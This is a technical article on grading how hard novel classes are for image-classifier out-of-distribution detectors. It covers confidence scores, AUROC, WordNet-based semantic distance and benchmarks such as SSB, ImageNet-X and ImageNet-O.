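# Grading how hard novel classes are to detect, by semantic distance and by model

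## Novel classes, confidence scores and the near-versus-far split

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list of training classes, also called in-distribution (ID) classes. Any class absent from the labelled training set is a novel class, or OOD class. In image classification, a detector usually has to tell pictures of novel classes from pictures of training classes, so that a system can pass the unfamiliar ones to a person or fall back on a cautious default. Open-set recognition research has essentially the same goal.

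Some novel classes are much harder to detect than others. For a classifier trained on animals and household objects, a handwritten digit is usually easy to flag, while a class that closely resembles one of the training animals can be almost impossible to flag. Most benchmarks account for this by sorting their test sets into "near" and "far" groups. A smaller body of work grades difficulty more finely.

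### Why a classifier always gives an answer

ImageNet-1K, the standard training set for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, including the monarch butterfly but not the viceroy, a different species with very similar wings. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) use the pair as an example of an extremely hard case in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. A black line across the viceroy's hindwing distinguishes the two, but every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures "monarch".

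A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K outputs 1,000 numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the 1,000 probabilities add up to one. The class with the largest probability becomes the label. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so it always gives a viceroy the name of a training class, which is wrong.

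A classifier's probabilities often don't spread out evenly when a picture is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small lead among the logits into a large lead among the probabilities.

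*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains the same overconfidence in terms of conditional probability. A softmax output is the probability of a class *given that* the picture shows a training class. This equals the joint probability (this class, and a training-class picture) divided by the probability of a training-class picture. If a strange image has a joint probability of only 0.09 and a 0.1 probability of showing any training class, the classifier reports 0.09/0.1, or 0.9.

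Novel classes can still be detected, because the model's top probability tends to be lower for them than for training classes, even when both are high. Detection depends on how the scores rank, and their absolute size can be misleading.

### ImageNet and WordNet

ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. A more general concept is a hypernym of the concepts below it, and they are its hyponyms, so "bear" is a hypernym of "brown bear" and "brown bear" is a hyponym of "bear". Concepts directly under the same hypernym, such as "brown bear" and "Asiatic black bear", are siblings.

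ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images and a validation set with 50 images per class. ImageNet-21K has about 21,000 classes, including those of ImageNet-1K. The other classes are convenient to use as novel classes because their images come from the same source as ImageNet-1K's and are similar in style and quality.

Some of that remainder is not novel. ImageNet-21K has a class "bear", and a picture in it may well show a brown bear. A classifier that confidently answers "brown bear" is then right. Galil and colleagues therefore remove every hypernym and hyponym of a training class before testing, but keep its siblings.

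A picture can also show a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, such as a cartoon of a brown bear. Hsu and colleagues call this non-semantic shift (covariate shift is the more common term) and distinguish it from semantic shift, where the class itself is new. Test sets taken from another collection of photographs usually contain both, so a detector that seems to be responding to the class may be responding to the style of the pictures.

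### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number for each image that should be high for training classes and low for novel ones. A classifier and a score together make a detector, which accepts images that score above a chosen threshold and flags those below it. Six scores recur in the experiments on graded difficulty, and all of them work on an already trained classifier.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a model assigns to its predicted label. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it is still the usual one.

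The maximum logit score is the largest logit before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommends it for training sets with many look-alike classes, where a classifier can split a familiar picture's probability among several labels. In a three-class classifier, for example, a picture with logits 8, 8 and 0 clearly belongs to one of the first two classes, but its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is only 0.50. A picture with logits 4, 0 and 0 is a much weaker match, yet its MSP is 0.96. The maximum logit ranks the first picture higher, at 8 against 4.

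Entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the classes, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and is highest when every class has the same probability. Its negative serves as a confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a similar score, the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, and its detection results correlated highly with those of MSP.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to MSP. It divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. It also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, because this tends to raise the score of a training-class image more than that of a novel one. Hsu and colleagues set the temperature at 1,000. At that temperature, ranking images by score is nearly the same as ranking them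 by the gap between the top logit and the average logit.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features of an image, the list of numbers from which the network computes the logits. Each training class has a mean feature vector *μ*, and all classes share a covariance matrix *Σ* that describes how features scatter around the means. For an image with features *f*, the squared distance to a class is (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*), which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The score is the negative of the distance to the closest class.

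Nearest neighbours (KNN) uses the stored features of individual training images instead of class means. It measures the distance from a new image's features to the *k*-th closest stored neighbour. A short distance means high confidence.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

The standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a random training-class image gets a higher score than a random novel-class image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three training-class images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel-class images score 0.7 and 0.5. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

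The other common measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold. It is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, usually with training-class images as the positives. The threshold lets 95% of those images pass, and FPR95 is the share of novel images that also pass. In the example, all three training-class images must pass to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.6. One of the two novel images also passes, so FPR95 is 50%.

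Some authors instead treat novel images as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of training-class images that the detector wrongly flags as novel when it detects 95% of the novel ones. For the same five scores, this is one in three, or 33%. AUROC is the same either way, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing papers.

Hendrycks and colleagues report both measures for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-1K and tested on pictures of textures. MSP had an AUROC of 0.80 and an FPR95 of 68%, while the maximum logit had 0.87 and 56%. Novel images are the positives here, so even the maximum logit wrongly flagged more than half of the familiar pictures when set to catch 95% of the textures. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten quite distinct classes, the maximum logit's AUROC was barely higher than MSP's (0.902 against 0.901).

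### Near and far test sets

The current near-versus-far split comes largely from OpenOOD, a shared code base with standard benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) classes test sets that resemble the training classes as near-OOD and the rest as far-OOD. For CIFAR-10 it sorts them by content, so CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near because they also show objects, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far.

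For ImageNet-1K they gave this up. With 1,000 diverse classes, almost anything resembles something on the list, so they looked at how well detectors performed on each test set and assigned the hard ones to the near group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows the convention and describes the ImageNet split as empirical. Here are the five sets, with the results that *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports for a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions:

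| Test set | Group | Contents | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 images, 980 classes from ImageNet-21K | 0.802 | 70.0% |
| NINCO | near | 5,879 images, checked by hand | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| iNaturalist | far | plant species | 0.997 | 0.4% |
| Textures | far | surface patterns | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| OpenImage-O | far | varied images from Open Images | 0.937 | 32.3% |

SSB-hard is the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects its classes by their position in WordNet. Difficulty varies widely within the table's far group, where the detector missed almost nothing on iNaturalist but about a third of OpenImage-O. Stronger detectors narrow the gaps but don't close them. In the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) comparison, the best AUROC was 0.927 on SSB-hard and 0.988 on OpenImage-O. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds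 a third group, "extreme-OOD", which extends the easy end of the scale, where detectors already did best. For ImageNet-1K, this group consists of handwritten digits and small greyscale images of clothing.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets by difficulty, so their finding that near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet is partly true by construction. Their CIFAR-100 results are a fairer test because they sorted those sets by content, and there some detectors scored higher on the near group than on the far group. MSP on a ResNet-18 scored 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group. ODIN's scores were closer, at 0.799 and 0.793.

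Images in a "far" set don't necessarily look different from ImageNet either. An older ImageNet protocol used iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places, as its far sets. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) checks them with CLIP, which represents every image as a point in a shared space. It places half of the ImageNet validation images in a gallery, then measures how similar each remaining validation image and each far-set image is to its closest match there. A similarity cut-off that admitted 95% of the remaining validation images also admitted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images from the far sets. One photograph of an igloo appeared in both Places and ImageNet. The test is crude, since a forest scene can resemble the background of many ImageNet animal photos without containing any of those animals. Still, plain visual distance from ImageNet can't be what makes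 these sets easy for detectors.

### What a pooled AUROC hides

A benchmark usually reports one AUROC over many novel classes. As long as the training-class images stay the same, that figure is exactly a weighted mean of the AUROCs for the separate classes. Take *n* training-class images and a novel class *c* with *m*<sub>c</sub> images. The AUROC for that class is its number of correctly ordered pairs divided by *n* × *m*<sub>c</sub>. Now pool *K* classes with *M* images in total. The correctly ordered pairs add up, and there are *n* × *M* pairs altogether, so

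AUROC(pooled) = (*m*₁/*M*) × AUROC₁ + … + (*m*<sub>K</sub>/*M*) × AUROC<sub>K</sub>

If the two novel images in the worked example belong to different classes, the class of the image that scored 0.7 has an AUROC of 2/3 and the class of the image that scored 0.5 has an AUROC of 1. The mean is 5/6, as before. FPR95 averages in the same way when training-class images are the positives, because the threshold then depends only on those images. When novel images are the positives, the threshold changes with the mix of novel classes, so averaging the per-class values no longer gives the overall FPR95.

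Very different detectors can therefore get the same overall score. Suppose half of the novel images are easy to detect and half are hard. A detector that scores 0.95 on the easy half and 0.65 on the hard half scores 0.80 overall, and so does one that scores 0.85 and 0.75. Anyone worried about look-alikes should prefer the second detector, but can't identify it from the overall score.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that MSP scored 0.760 on the near group and 0.852 on the far group, while KNN scored 0.711 and 0.902. Both methods average about 0.806 when the two groups are weighted equally.

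Reporting near and far separately shows that difference, but each group's score is still an average over many classes, 980 in SSB-hard alone. If all the near-OOD images were pooled, 89% would come from SSB-hard, and NINCO would barely affect the result. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over test sets, so that each set counts equally, but that average still doesn't show which SSB-hard classes are easy to detect and which are nearly impossible.

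### Predicted and measured difficulty

To grade novel classes more finely, a benchmark has to order them. It can set the order before running any classifier, for example by counting the WordNet steps from each novel class to the nearest training class, or by measuring distances in CLIP's embedding space if the classifier being tested is a different model. Such an order predicts difficulty from semantic distance, and the prediction can be wrong, as it was for MSP on CIFAR-100.

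The alternative is to run the classifier and rank the classes by its output. Galil and colleagues average the confidence score over sample images of each novel class and treat a high average as a sign that the class is hard to detect. This measures difficulty for a particular model, but the ranking depends on that model and that score. Zhang and colleagues object that two detectors would then be tested on different images at the same nominal difficulty level, which makes them harder to compare.

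A fixed test set can also be unfair. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 wrongly gave them high confidence under MSP, and that ResNet-50 ranked last among the 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested on it.

OpenOOD uses "near" and "far" for predicted difficulty on CIFAR and for measured difficulty on ImageNet. The gap between the two groups on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that closeness in meaning makes a class hard to detect. Testing that claim requires a semantic distance chosen before detection difficulty is measured, and WordNet is the most obvious source.

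## Ranking classes by distance in the WordNet tree

One simple measure of the distance between two classes in WordNet is the number of links on the shortest path between them. A brown bear and an Asiatic black bear are two links apart, one up to "bear" and one down. A brown bear and a teapot are many links apart, because the path goes up to a concept general enough to cover both animals and crockery.

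A novel class has 1,000 such distances, one for each class in ImageNet-1K. To rank novel classes, a benchmark has to reduce each class's distances to one number. Some benchmarks sum the distances and others keep only the shortest, and these two rules can rank the same two classes in opposite orders.

### Adding up all the distances

The Semantic Shift Benchmark uses the sum. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, wanted to test detectors on semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. They took their novel classes from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of ImageNet-21K that drops classes with few images and keeps about 11,000. Excluding the ImageNet-1K classes, all of which it contains, leaves about 10,000 candidates.

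The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) ranks each candidate class by the sum of its path distances in the WordNet tree to the 1,000 training classes. The "Easy" split contains 1,000 distant classes, and the "Hard" split contains 1,000 close ones. Each class has 50 test images, so each split is as large as the ImageNet-1K validation set. OpenOOD takes its SSB-hard set from the Hard split.

The two detectors tested on a ResNet-50 were the maximum logit and ARPL+. ARPL+ learns a "reciprocal point" for each training class, which represents everything outside that class in feature space. An image gets a high score if it lies far from at least one of these points. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.787 on the Easy split and 0.728 on the Hard split, and ARPL+ had 0.793 and 0.740. Closeness in the tree therefore lowered each detector's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06.

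Earlier work on open-set recognition graded difficulty by "openness", which depends only on the ratio of novel classes to training classes. Vaze and colleagues tested how much the number of novel classes matters by drawing 1,000 and then 10,000 of them at random. The increase lowered AUROC by only about 0.006.

That result is not very surprising, because a pooled AUROC is a weighted mean over the novel classes, and adding more classes from the same pool should not systematically raise or lower it. But the control does show how much AUROC can vary by chance. Ten thousand classes is nearly the whole pool, so the control in effect compares a random thousand with the pool's average, and the two differed by only about 0.006. The gap between the thousand distant classes and the thousand close ones was almost ten times that size, so tree distance does carry some information about difficulty.

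The gap between the Hard and Easy splits isn't large, though, and the Easy split is not very easy. The maximum logit reached 0.87 on textures in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the gap between the Easy split and textures is larger than the one between Hard and Easy. This comparison is rough, since the two networks may have been trained differently. One likely reason for the larger gap is that the Easy classes come from ImageNet, like the training classes, so a detector can't rely much on differences in the style or source of the pictures.

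The benchmark also leaves about 8,000 candidate classes unused, so it provides only two points, and a difficulty curve would need many. Label errors in the Hard split make the lower point hard to interpret.

### The sum against the nearest class

Suppose a novel class X is 2 steps from one training class and 14 steps from each of the other 999. Its total distance is 2 + 999 × 14 = 13,988. A second novel class, Y, is 8 steps from each of the 1,000 training classes, for a total of 8,000. Classes closer to the training set should be harder to detect, so Y ranks as harder by total distance, but X ranks as harder by distance to the nearest training class (2 steps against 8).

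X's one close relative barely affects the sum. Removing that class from the training set would lower X's total by 2, to 13,986, even though X's nearest training class would then be 14 steps away instead of 2. In practice the sum measures the average distance to the training set, and one class in a thousand has almost no influence on that average.

For detection, the nearest training class seems more relevant. One close look-alike is enough for a classifier to mistake a novel class for a known one, such as a viceroy for a monarch, however different the novel class is from the other training classes. MSP and the maximum logit both depend on the training class that fits the picture best. Being moderately close to many classes can even make a novel class easier to detect with MSP, because those classes split the probability.

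Ranking by summed distance and ranking by distance to the nearest class may often agree on real classes, because a novel species in a crowded part of the tree is likely to have both a close neighbour and a fairly low total. Vaze and colleagues illustrate the two ImageNet splits by pairing novel classes with their most similar training classes, and the Hard pairs look much more alike than the Easy ones. There are only a few examples, but they suggest that sorting by the sum also partly captured the effect of the nearest class.

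The same paper uses the nearest-class rule for three smaller test sets, which cover birds, cars and aircraft. Only the bird set uses visual attributes. Annotators marked every bird photo for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, so each of the 200 species has a list of how often each attribute occurs. Vaze and colleagues compare two species by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is between 0 and 1. A novel species' score is its similarity to the closest of the 100 training species. They tried a million random choices of training species and kept the one that gave the hardest novel species, so this set is harder than a typical random draw.

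Cars are ranked by comparing their class names, which contain a make, model, body type and year. The hardest novel cars differ from a training car only in the year, while the easiest share only the make. Aircraft are ranked using a small tree of manufacturers, families and variants. An Easy aircraft comes from a manufacturer with no training classes, and a Hard one belongs to the same family as a training class. A third group, Medium, is merged with the Hard group when reporting AUROC.

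| Training set | Grading of novel classes | Maximum logit, Easy / Hard | ARPL+, Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Sum of tree distances | 0.787 / 0.728 | 0.793 / 0.740 |
| Birds, 100 classes | Closest match in visual attributes | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.835 / 0.755 |
| Cars, 98 classes | Closest match in name | 0.922 / 0.811 | 0.928 / 0.823 |
| Aircraft, 50 classes | Closest match in a product tree | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.870 / 0.777 |

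The gap between Easy and Hard is at least 0.08 in all three smaller sets and less than 0.06 on ImageNet. This fits the idea that the nearest class predicts difficulty better than the sum, but the evidence is weak because the sets also differ in size, subject and similarity measure. A fair comparison would grade the same ImageNet classes by both rules.

The bird results also show that merging the Medium and Hard groups hides a drop in performance between them. The paper reports each group's average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are really novel, averaged over many thresholds. The maximum logit scored 0.671 on Easy, 0.582 on Medium and 0.472 on Hard, so performance falls about as much from Medium to Hard as from Easy to Medium. These figures are comparable because the groups have nearly the same number of images (915, 1,004 and 991). The aircraft results also fall, from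 0.692 to 0.582 and then 0.396, but the Hard group there is smaller, which lowers average precision by itself.

### Lin similarity and five levels of distance

A different way to improve on the sum is to change how the distance between two classes is measured in the first place. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, use Lin similarity, which replaces the number of links with the amount of information two concepts share:

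sim(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 2 × IC(LCS(*c*₁, *c*₂)) / (IC(*c*₁) + IC(*c*₂))

LCS is the lowest common subsumer, the most specific concept that covers both *c*₁ and *c*₂. For two kinds of bear, it is "bear". IC is the information content, −log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that lie at or below *c*. The top concept, "entity", covers every concept, so its *p* is 1 and its information content is 0. A very specific concept covers few concepts, so its information content is high.

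In a hierarchy of 10,000 concepts, a class with nothing below it has an information content of 4, using logarithms to base 10. If the smallest group that contains two such classes has 100 members, the group's information content is 2, and the similarity between the classes is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If the group has only 10 members, the similarity rises to 0.75. If the classes share only "entity", it is 0.

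Sariyildiz and colleagues measure a novel class's similarity to the whole training set as its highest similarity to any ImageNet-1K class. This is the nearest-class rule, so they would rank X as closer than Y.

The ImageNet-CoG benchmark (for "concept generalization") starts from the 21,841 concepts in ImageNet-21K. It excludes the ImageNet-1K classes and all of their ancestors, everything under "person", concepts with fewer than 782 images, and 70 others judged offensive or too vague. It also excludes any remaining concept that is an ancestor of another. This leaves 5,146 concepts, which are sorted by similarity and divided into five levels of 1,000, with small gaps in between. Level 1 is the closest to ImageNet-1K and level 5 the most distant.

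They used these levels to test transfer of features, not detection. They froze 31 pre-trained networks, extracted features from each and trained a new linear classifier on the labelled images of each level, using labels that a detector does not get. The accuracy of that classifier measures how well features learned on ImageNet-1K separate the new concepts from one another.

Distant concepts should be hard to transfer to, because the features are less suited to them, but easy to detect as novel. If WordNet distance predicts difficulty in both tasks, level 5 would be the hardest level for transfer and the easiest for detection, but the study covers only transfer.

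For transfer, the prediction held. Accuracy fell at every step from level 1 to level 5 for all 31 models. Here are four of them on ImageNet-1K and the first three levels:

| Model | ImageNet-1K | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 79.6% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained with ReLabel | 78.6% | 64.9% | 58.8% | 54.8% |
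| ResNet-50 trained with DINO | 74.8% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% |

The order of the models changes with distance. DINO, a training method that uses no labels, has the lowest accuracy of the four on ImageNet-1K and the highest on every level of new concepts. ReLabel, which trains on a version of ImageNet-1K with several labels per image, raises accuracy on the training classes but lowers it on all the others. The transformer's lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 shrinks from 3.8 percentage points to 0.1, and on level 5 the transformer falls slightly behind. A single test set of new concepts would not have shown that gradual change.

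The decline might instead have occurred because the concepts in the distant levels are harder for any model to tell apart. To check, Sariyildiz and colleagues retrained an entire ResNet-50 on each level, so that its features could adapt to the new concepts. The frozen features fell further and further behind the retrained ones from ImageNet-1K to level 5. This suggests that distance from the training classes matters, beyond any general differences in difficulty between the levels.

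They also measured distance without WordNet, using a language model trained on Wikipedia to turn each concept's name and description into a vector. They sorted the same 5,000 concepts by how similar their vectors were to those of the ImageNet-1K concepts. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell less across these levels than across the WordNet levels, especially in the last three. For transfer, at least, the hand-built hierarchy separated easy concepts from hard ones better than this text embedding did.

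Models trained on web images are a problem for any benchmark of this kind, because nobody can be sure that the "new" concepts were absent from their training data. The same applies to detectors built on models pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Vaze and colleagues point this out about a vision transformer that did unusually well on their splits.

### Putting siblings on opposite sides

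Some benchmarks use the tree only to find close relatives of the training classes, without ranking them. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, train on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. A class from the other 800 is a candidate for the near group if it lies anywhere below the parent of a training class. "Can opener" qualifies because it is under "hand tool", the parent of the training class "plunger". They pick 200 of the candidates at random.

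Their far group comes from three other collections, which cover food, objects and scenes. They look up each class name in the tree and remove the class if the matching concept, or one of its ancestors, descendants or siblings, is an ImageNet class. For example, they remove any class with "knife" in its name. This leaves 32 food classes, 45 object classes and 82 scene classes.

This is a careful way to keep familiar classes out of the far group. But the far classes, unlike the near ones, come from outside ImageNet, so any gap between the two groups reflects differences between the collections as well as distance in meaning.

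ImageNet-X avoids this by taking both its training classes and its novel classes from ImageNet-1K. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) group the 1,000 classes under their 558 immediate parents and divide each parent's classes between training and novel, which gives 500 of each. For example, the dalmatian is a training class and the Great Pyrenees is a novel one.

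With 1,000 classes and 558 parents, at least 116 parents must have only one class each, so not every class can have a sibling on the other side of the split. ImageNet-X therefore contains some novel classes with no sibling in the training set, but reporting a single AUROC groups them with the Great Pyrenees as "hard".

Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors built on CLIP. They also ran them on two older groups of test sets, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as training classes. The "common" group pools OpenOOD's three far sets for ImageNet, and the "hard" group pools its two near sets, so most of the hard images come from SSB-hard. These are the AUROCs of four of the detectors:

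| Detector | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| CLIPN-A | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.810 |

MCM compares a picture only with the names of the training classes. The other three also use labels or prompts that stand for novel classes, and NegPrompt learns its prompts from 16 pictures of each training class.

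NegLabel ranked first of the nine detectors on the common sets, third on the hard sets and eighth on ImageNet-X. Someone who chose a detector from the common sets alone would therefore have picked one of the weakest at telling sibling classes apart. CLIPN-A was best on the hard sets but scored below NegPrompt on ImageNet-X.

The averages fit less well with a simple link between distance and difficulty. Eight of the nine detectors, all but CLIPN-A, did better on ImageNet-X than on SSB-hard, even though ImageNet-X deliberately splits sibling classes between known and novel, and most of SSB-hard comes from classes with a low total distance. A low total may be a poor guide to closeness, or SSB-hard may be hard for other reasons, including its label errors. ImageNet-X also has fewer training classes, only 500, so a novel picture has fewer chances to match one by accident. The results can't separate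 these explanations, but they show that sibling classes aren't always the hardest to detect.

### Counting close classes as familiar

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that it may be wrong to call a class novel if it is close enough to the training classes. They test a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, on pictures from ImageNet. Most benchmarks would treat nearly all ImageNet classes as novel for this classifier. But if it labels a picture of a bed "bedroom", or a mountain tent "campsite", a user would probably accept the answer.

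They therefore sorted the ImageNet classes by their similarity to the Places365 classes, averaging three scores based on paths in WordNet. The first is the inverse of the shortest path length. The second, Wu–Palmer similarity, has the same form as Lin similarity but uses a concept's depth in the tree instead of its information content. The third, Leacock–Chodorow, takes the logarithm of the path length relative to the depth of the whole hierarchy. Depending on which of three cut-offs is used, 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes count as familiar and the rest as novel.

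They also sorted the classes by hand. An ImageNet class counts as familiar if it appears in Places365 or shows something typical of a Places365 scene. This gave 356 familiar classes and 644 novel ones, which is far more overlap than the WordNet measure gave. The hand-sorted benchmark also includes pictures from SUN397, another collection of scenes.

The table shows the AUROC of four detectors. OODL, the only one not in the previous tests, trains a separate one-class classifier on features from one layer of the network.

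| Novel images | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| All ImageNet classes except 32 shared ones | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| WordNet sorting, 56 classes familiar | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.648 | 0.709 |
| WordNet sorting, 90 classes familiar | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| WordNet sorting, 140 classes familiar | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
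| Sorting by hand | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.724 | 0.675 |

OODL has the highest AUROC in the first five rows and the lowest in the last, where the maximum logit moves from second place to first. Which detector looks best therefore depends on the choice between WordNet and human judgement.

Changing the WordNet cut-off relabels the close classes from novel to familiar, so a detector should now give them *high* scores. The WordNet rows therefore don't form a scale of difficulty, but they do provide a rough check on the tree distance. With 140 classes relabelled, 28% of the familiar images come from ImageNet and 72% from Places365. If the classifier scored the relabelled images just like the remaining novel ones, they would outscore novel images half the time, while the Places365 images would do so at their earlier rate of about 0.698. The maximum logit's AUROC would then be 0.72 × 0.698 + 0.28 ×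 0.5, or about 0.64, compared with the actual 0.663. So the classes that WordNet places closest to the scenes were only slightly more familiar to the classifier than the others.

The higher scores in the last row may not mean that people do this job better, for two reasons. About 63% of the familiar images in the hand-sorted set come from SUN397, which shares 294 classes with Places365, so many of them should be easy to recognise as familiar. Recalcati and colleagues also suspect that some hand labels make the classifier's mistakes count as correct. Pictures of certain animals were labelled familiar, for example, and the classifier gave them high scores even when the setting was unfamiliar.

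### Uneven branches and missed likenesses

WordNet divides some parts of the world more finely than others. If an editor inserts one more concept between a novel class and its parent, every path from that class to a training class gains a link, so its nearest-class distance rises by 1 and its summed distance by 1,000. The class may then move towards the Easy end of the ranking, even though its pictures haven't changed. Conversely, a vague class attached near the top of the tree has fairly short paths to everything, so it can rank among the Hard classes by summed distance even if it doesn't look like any particular training class.

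Lin similarity is less sensitive to extra levels in the tree, because an extra level hardly changes how many concepts a group contains. It depends on how many concepts WordNet lists in each branch. In the worked example, two classes in a group of 100 had a similarity of 0.5, and two in a group of 10 had 0.75. If WordNet lists a hundred breeds of one animal and only ten of another, the breeds of the first will get lower similarity scores, regardless of how they look.

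A short path also doesn't guarantee that two things look similar. Plungers and can openers are close in the tree but easy to tell apart in a photograph. CIFAR-100's own hierarchy, which Kim and colleagues use for a smaller version of their benchmark, has a group of vehicles that includes lawn mowers, rockets and streetcars. Such pairs count as near-OOD, just as two species of bear do. Vaze and colleagues also found that the order of the cars' names didn't always match how similar the cars looked.

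The opposite error, where classes that a classifier confuses are far apart in WordNet, is more serious for a benchmark because it puts hard classes in the easy group. Recalcati and colleagues found that their scene classifier labelled ImageNet pictures of towers, lighthouses and telescopes "bank vault". They attributed this to the round shape, and WordNet does not link these concepts closely.

Other confusions came from things that often appear together. The classifier tended to label land animals "veterinarian's office" and sea creatures "underwater". The path measures follow only the links between general and specific concepts, so the distance between a dog and a veterinarian's office is large even though the two often appear in the same picture. This may matter less for a classifier trained on objects, although its training photographs also have backgrounds.

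Grading by the distance between classes also gives every picture in a class the same grade. Recalcati and colleagues note that pictures with the same ImageNet label can show very different scenes, and that a scene classifier should treat some of them as familiar and others as novel.

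## Ranking classes by a model's own confidence: how the benchmark is built

Grading novel classes by WordNet can put look-alikes in the easy group. A benchmark can avoid this by using a classifier's own output to determine which classes are hard. Galil and colleagues do this separately for every model they test. They designed their method as an alternative to ImageNet-O, which relies on the output of a single network.

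### A test set built to fool one network

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-O (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) because earlier test sets for ImageNet detectors came from unrelated collections and differed from ImageNet in many ways besides their classes. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet collection and kept the images that the ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. Graduate students then picked 2,000 clear images by hand. The ResNet-50 labelled one of these, a picture of verdigris (the green crust that forms on copper), "jigsaw puzzle" with 99% confidence.

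Using one network as the filter can be unfair to that network. The less its mistakes overlap with those of other networks, the more unfair the test is. Suppose two equally good networks each give high confidence to 5% of all novel pictures, and a test set contains only pictures that fool the first. The first network then fails on 100% of the test. The second fails on 5% if the two networks' mistakes are unrelated, and on 100% if they always make the same mistakes.

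Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the overlap is large. They tested networks that had no part in the selection, with 200 ImageNet-1K classes as the familiar ones. They scored each network by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is essentially average precision. With 10,000 familiar pictures and 2,000 novel ones, random guessing scores about 16.7%. A ResNet-18 scored 15.2%, AlexNet (a much older network) 15.4% and a ResNet-152 18.0%. The best network in the comparison, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored only 24.8%.

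So the images are hard for many networks, but not equally hard for all of them. Many of the 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested did quite well on ImageNet-O, while their ResNet-50 came last. In the original tests, a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly above five other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained that ResNet-50 from scratch, so it had the same architecture as the filter network but different weights. Galil and colleagues took theirs from a public collection. It may have been the filter network itself, which would explain why it came last. This is a guess, and the two studies also used different measures. If the guess is right, the bias affects the filter network's own weights more than the architecture in general.

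Research on language models found a similar bias. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the test questions of four language tasks with each of 18 models separately. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions the classifiers usually got right. They repeated this until each round removed few questions. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

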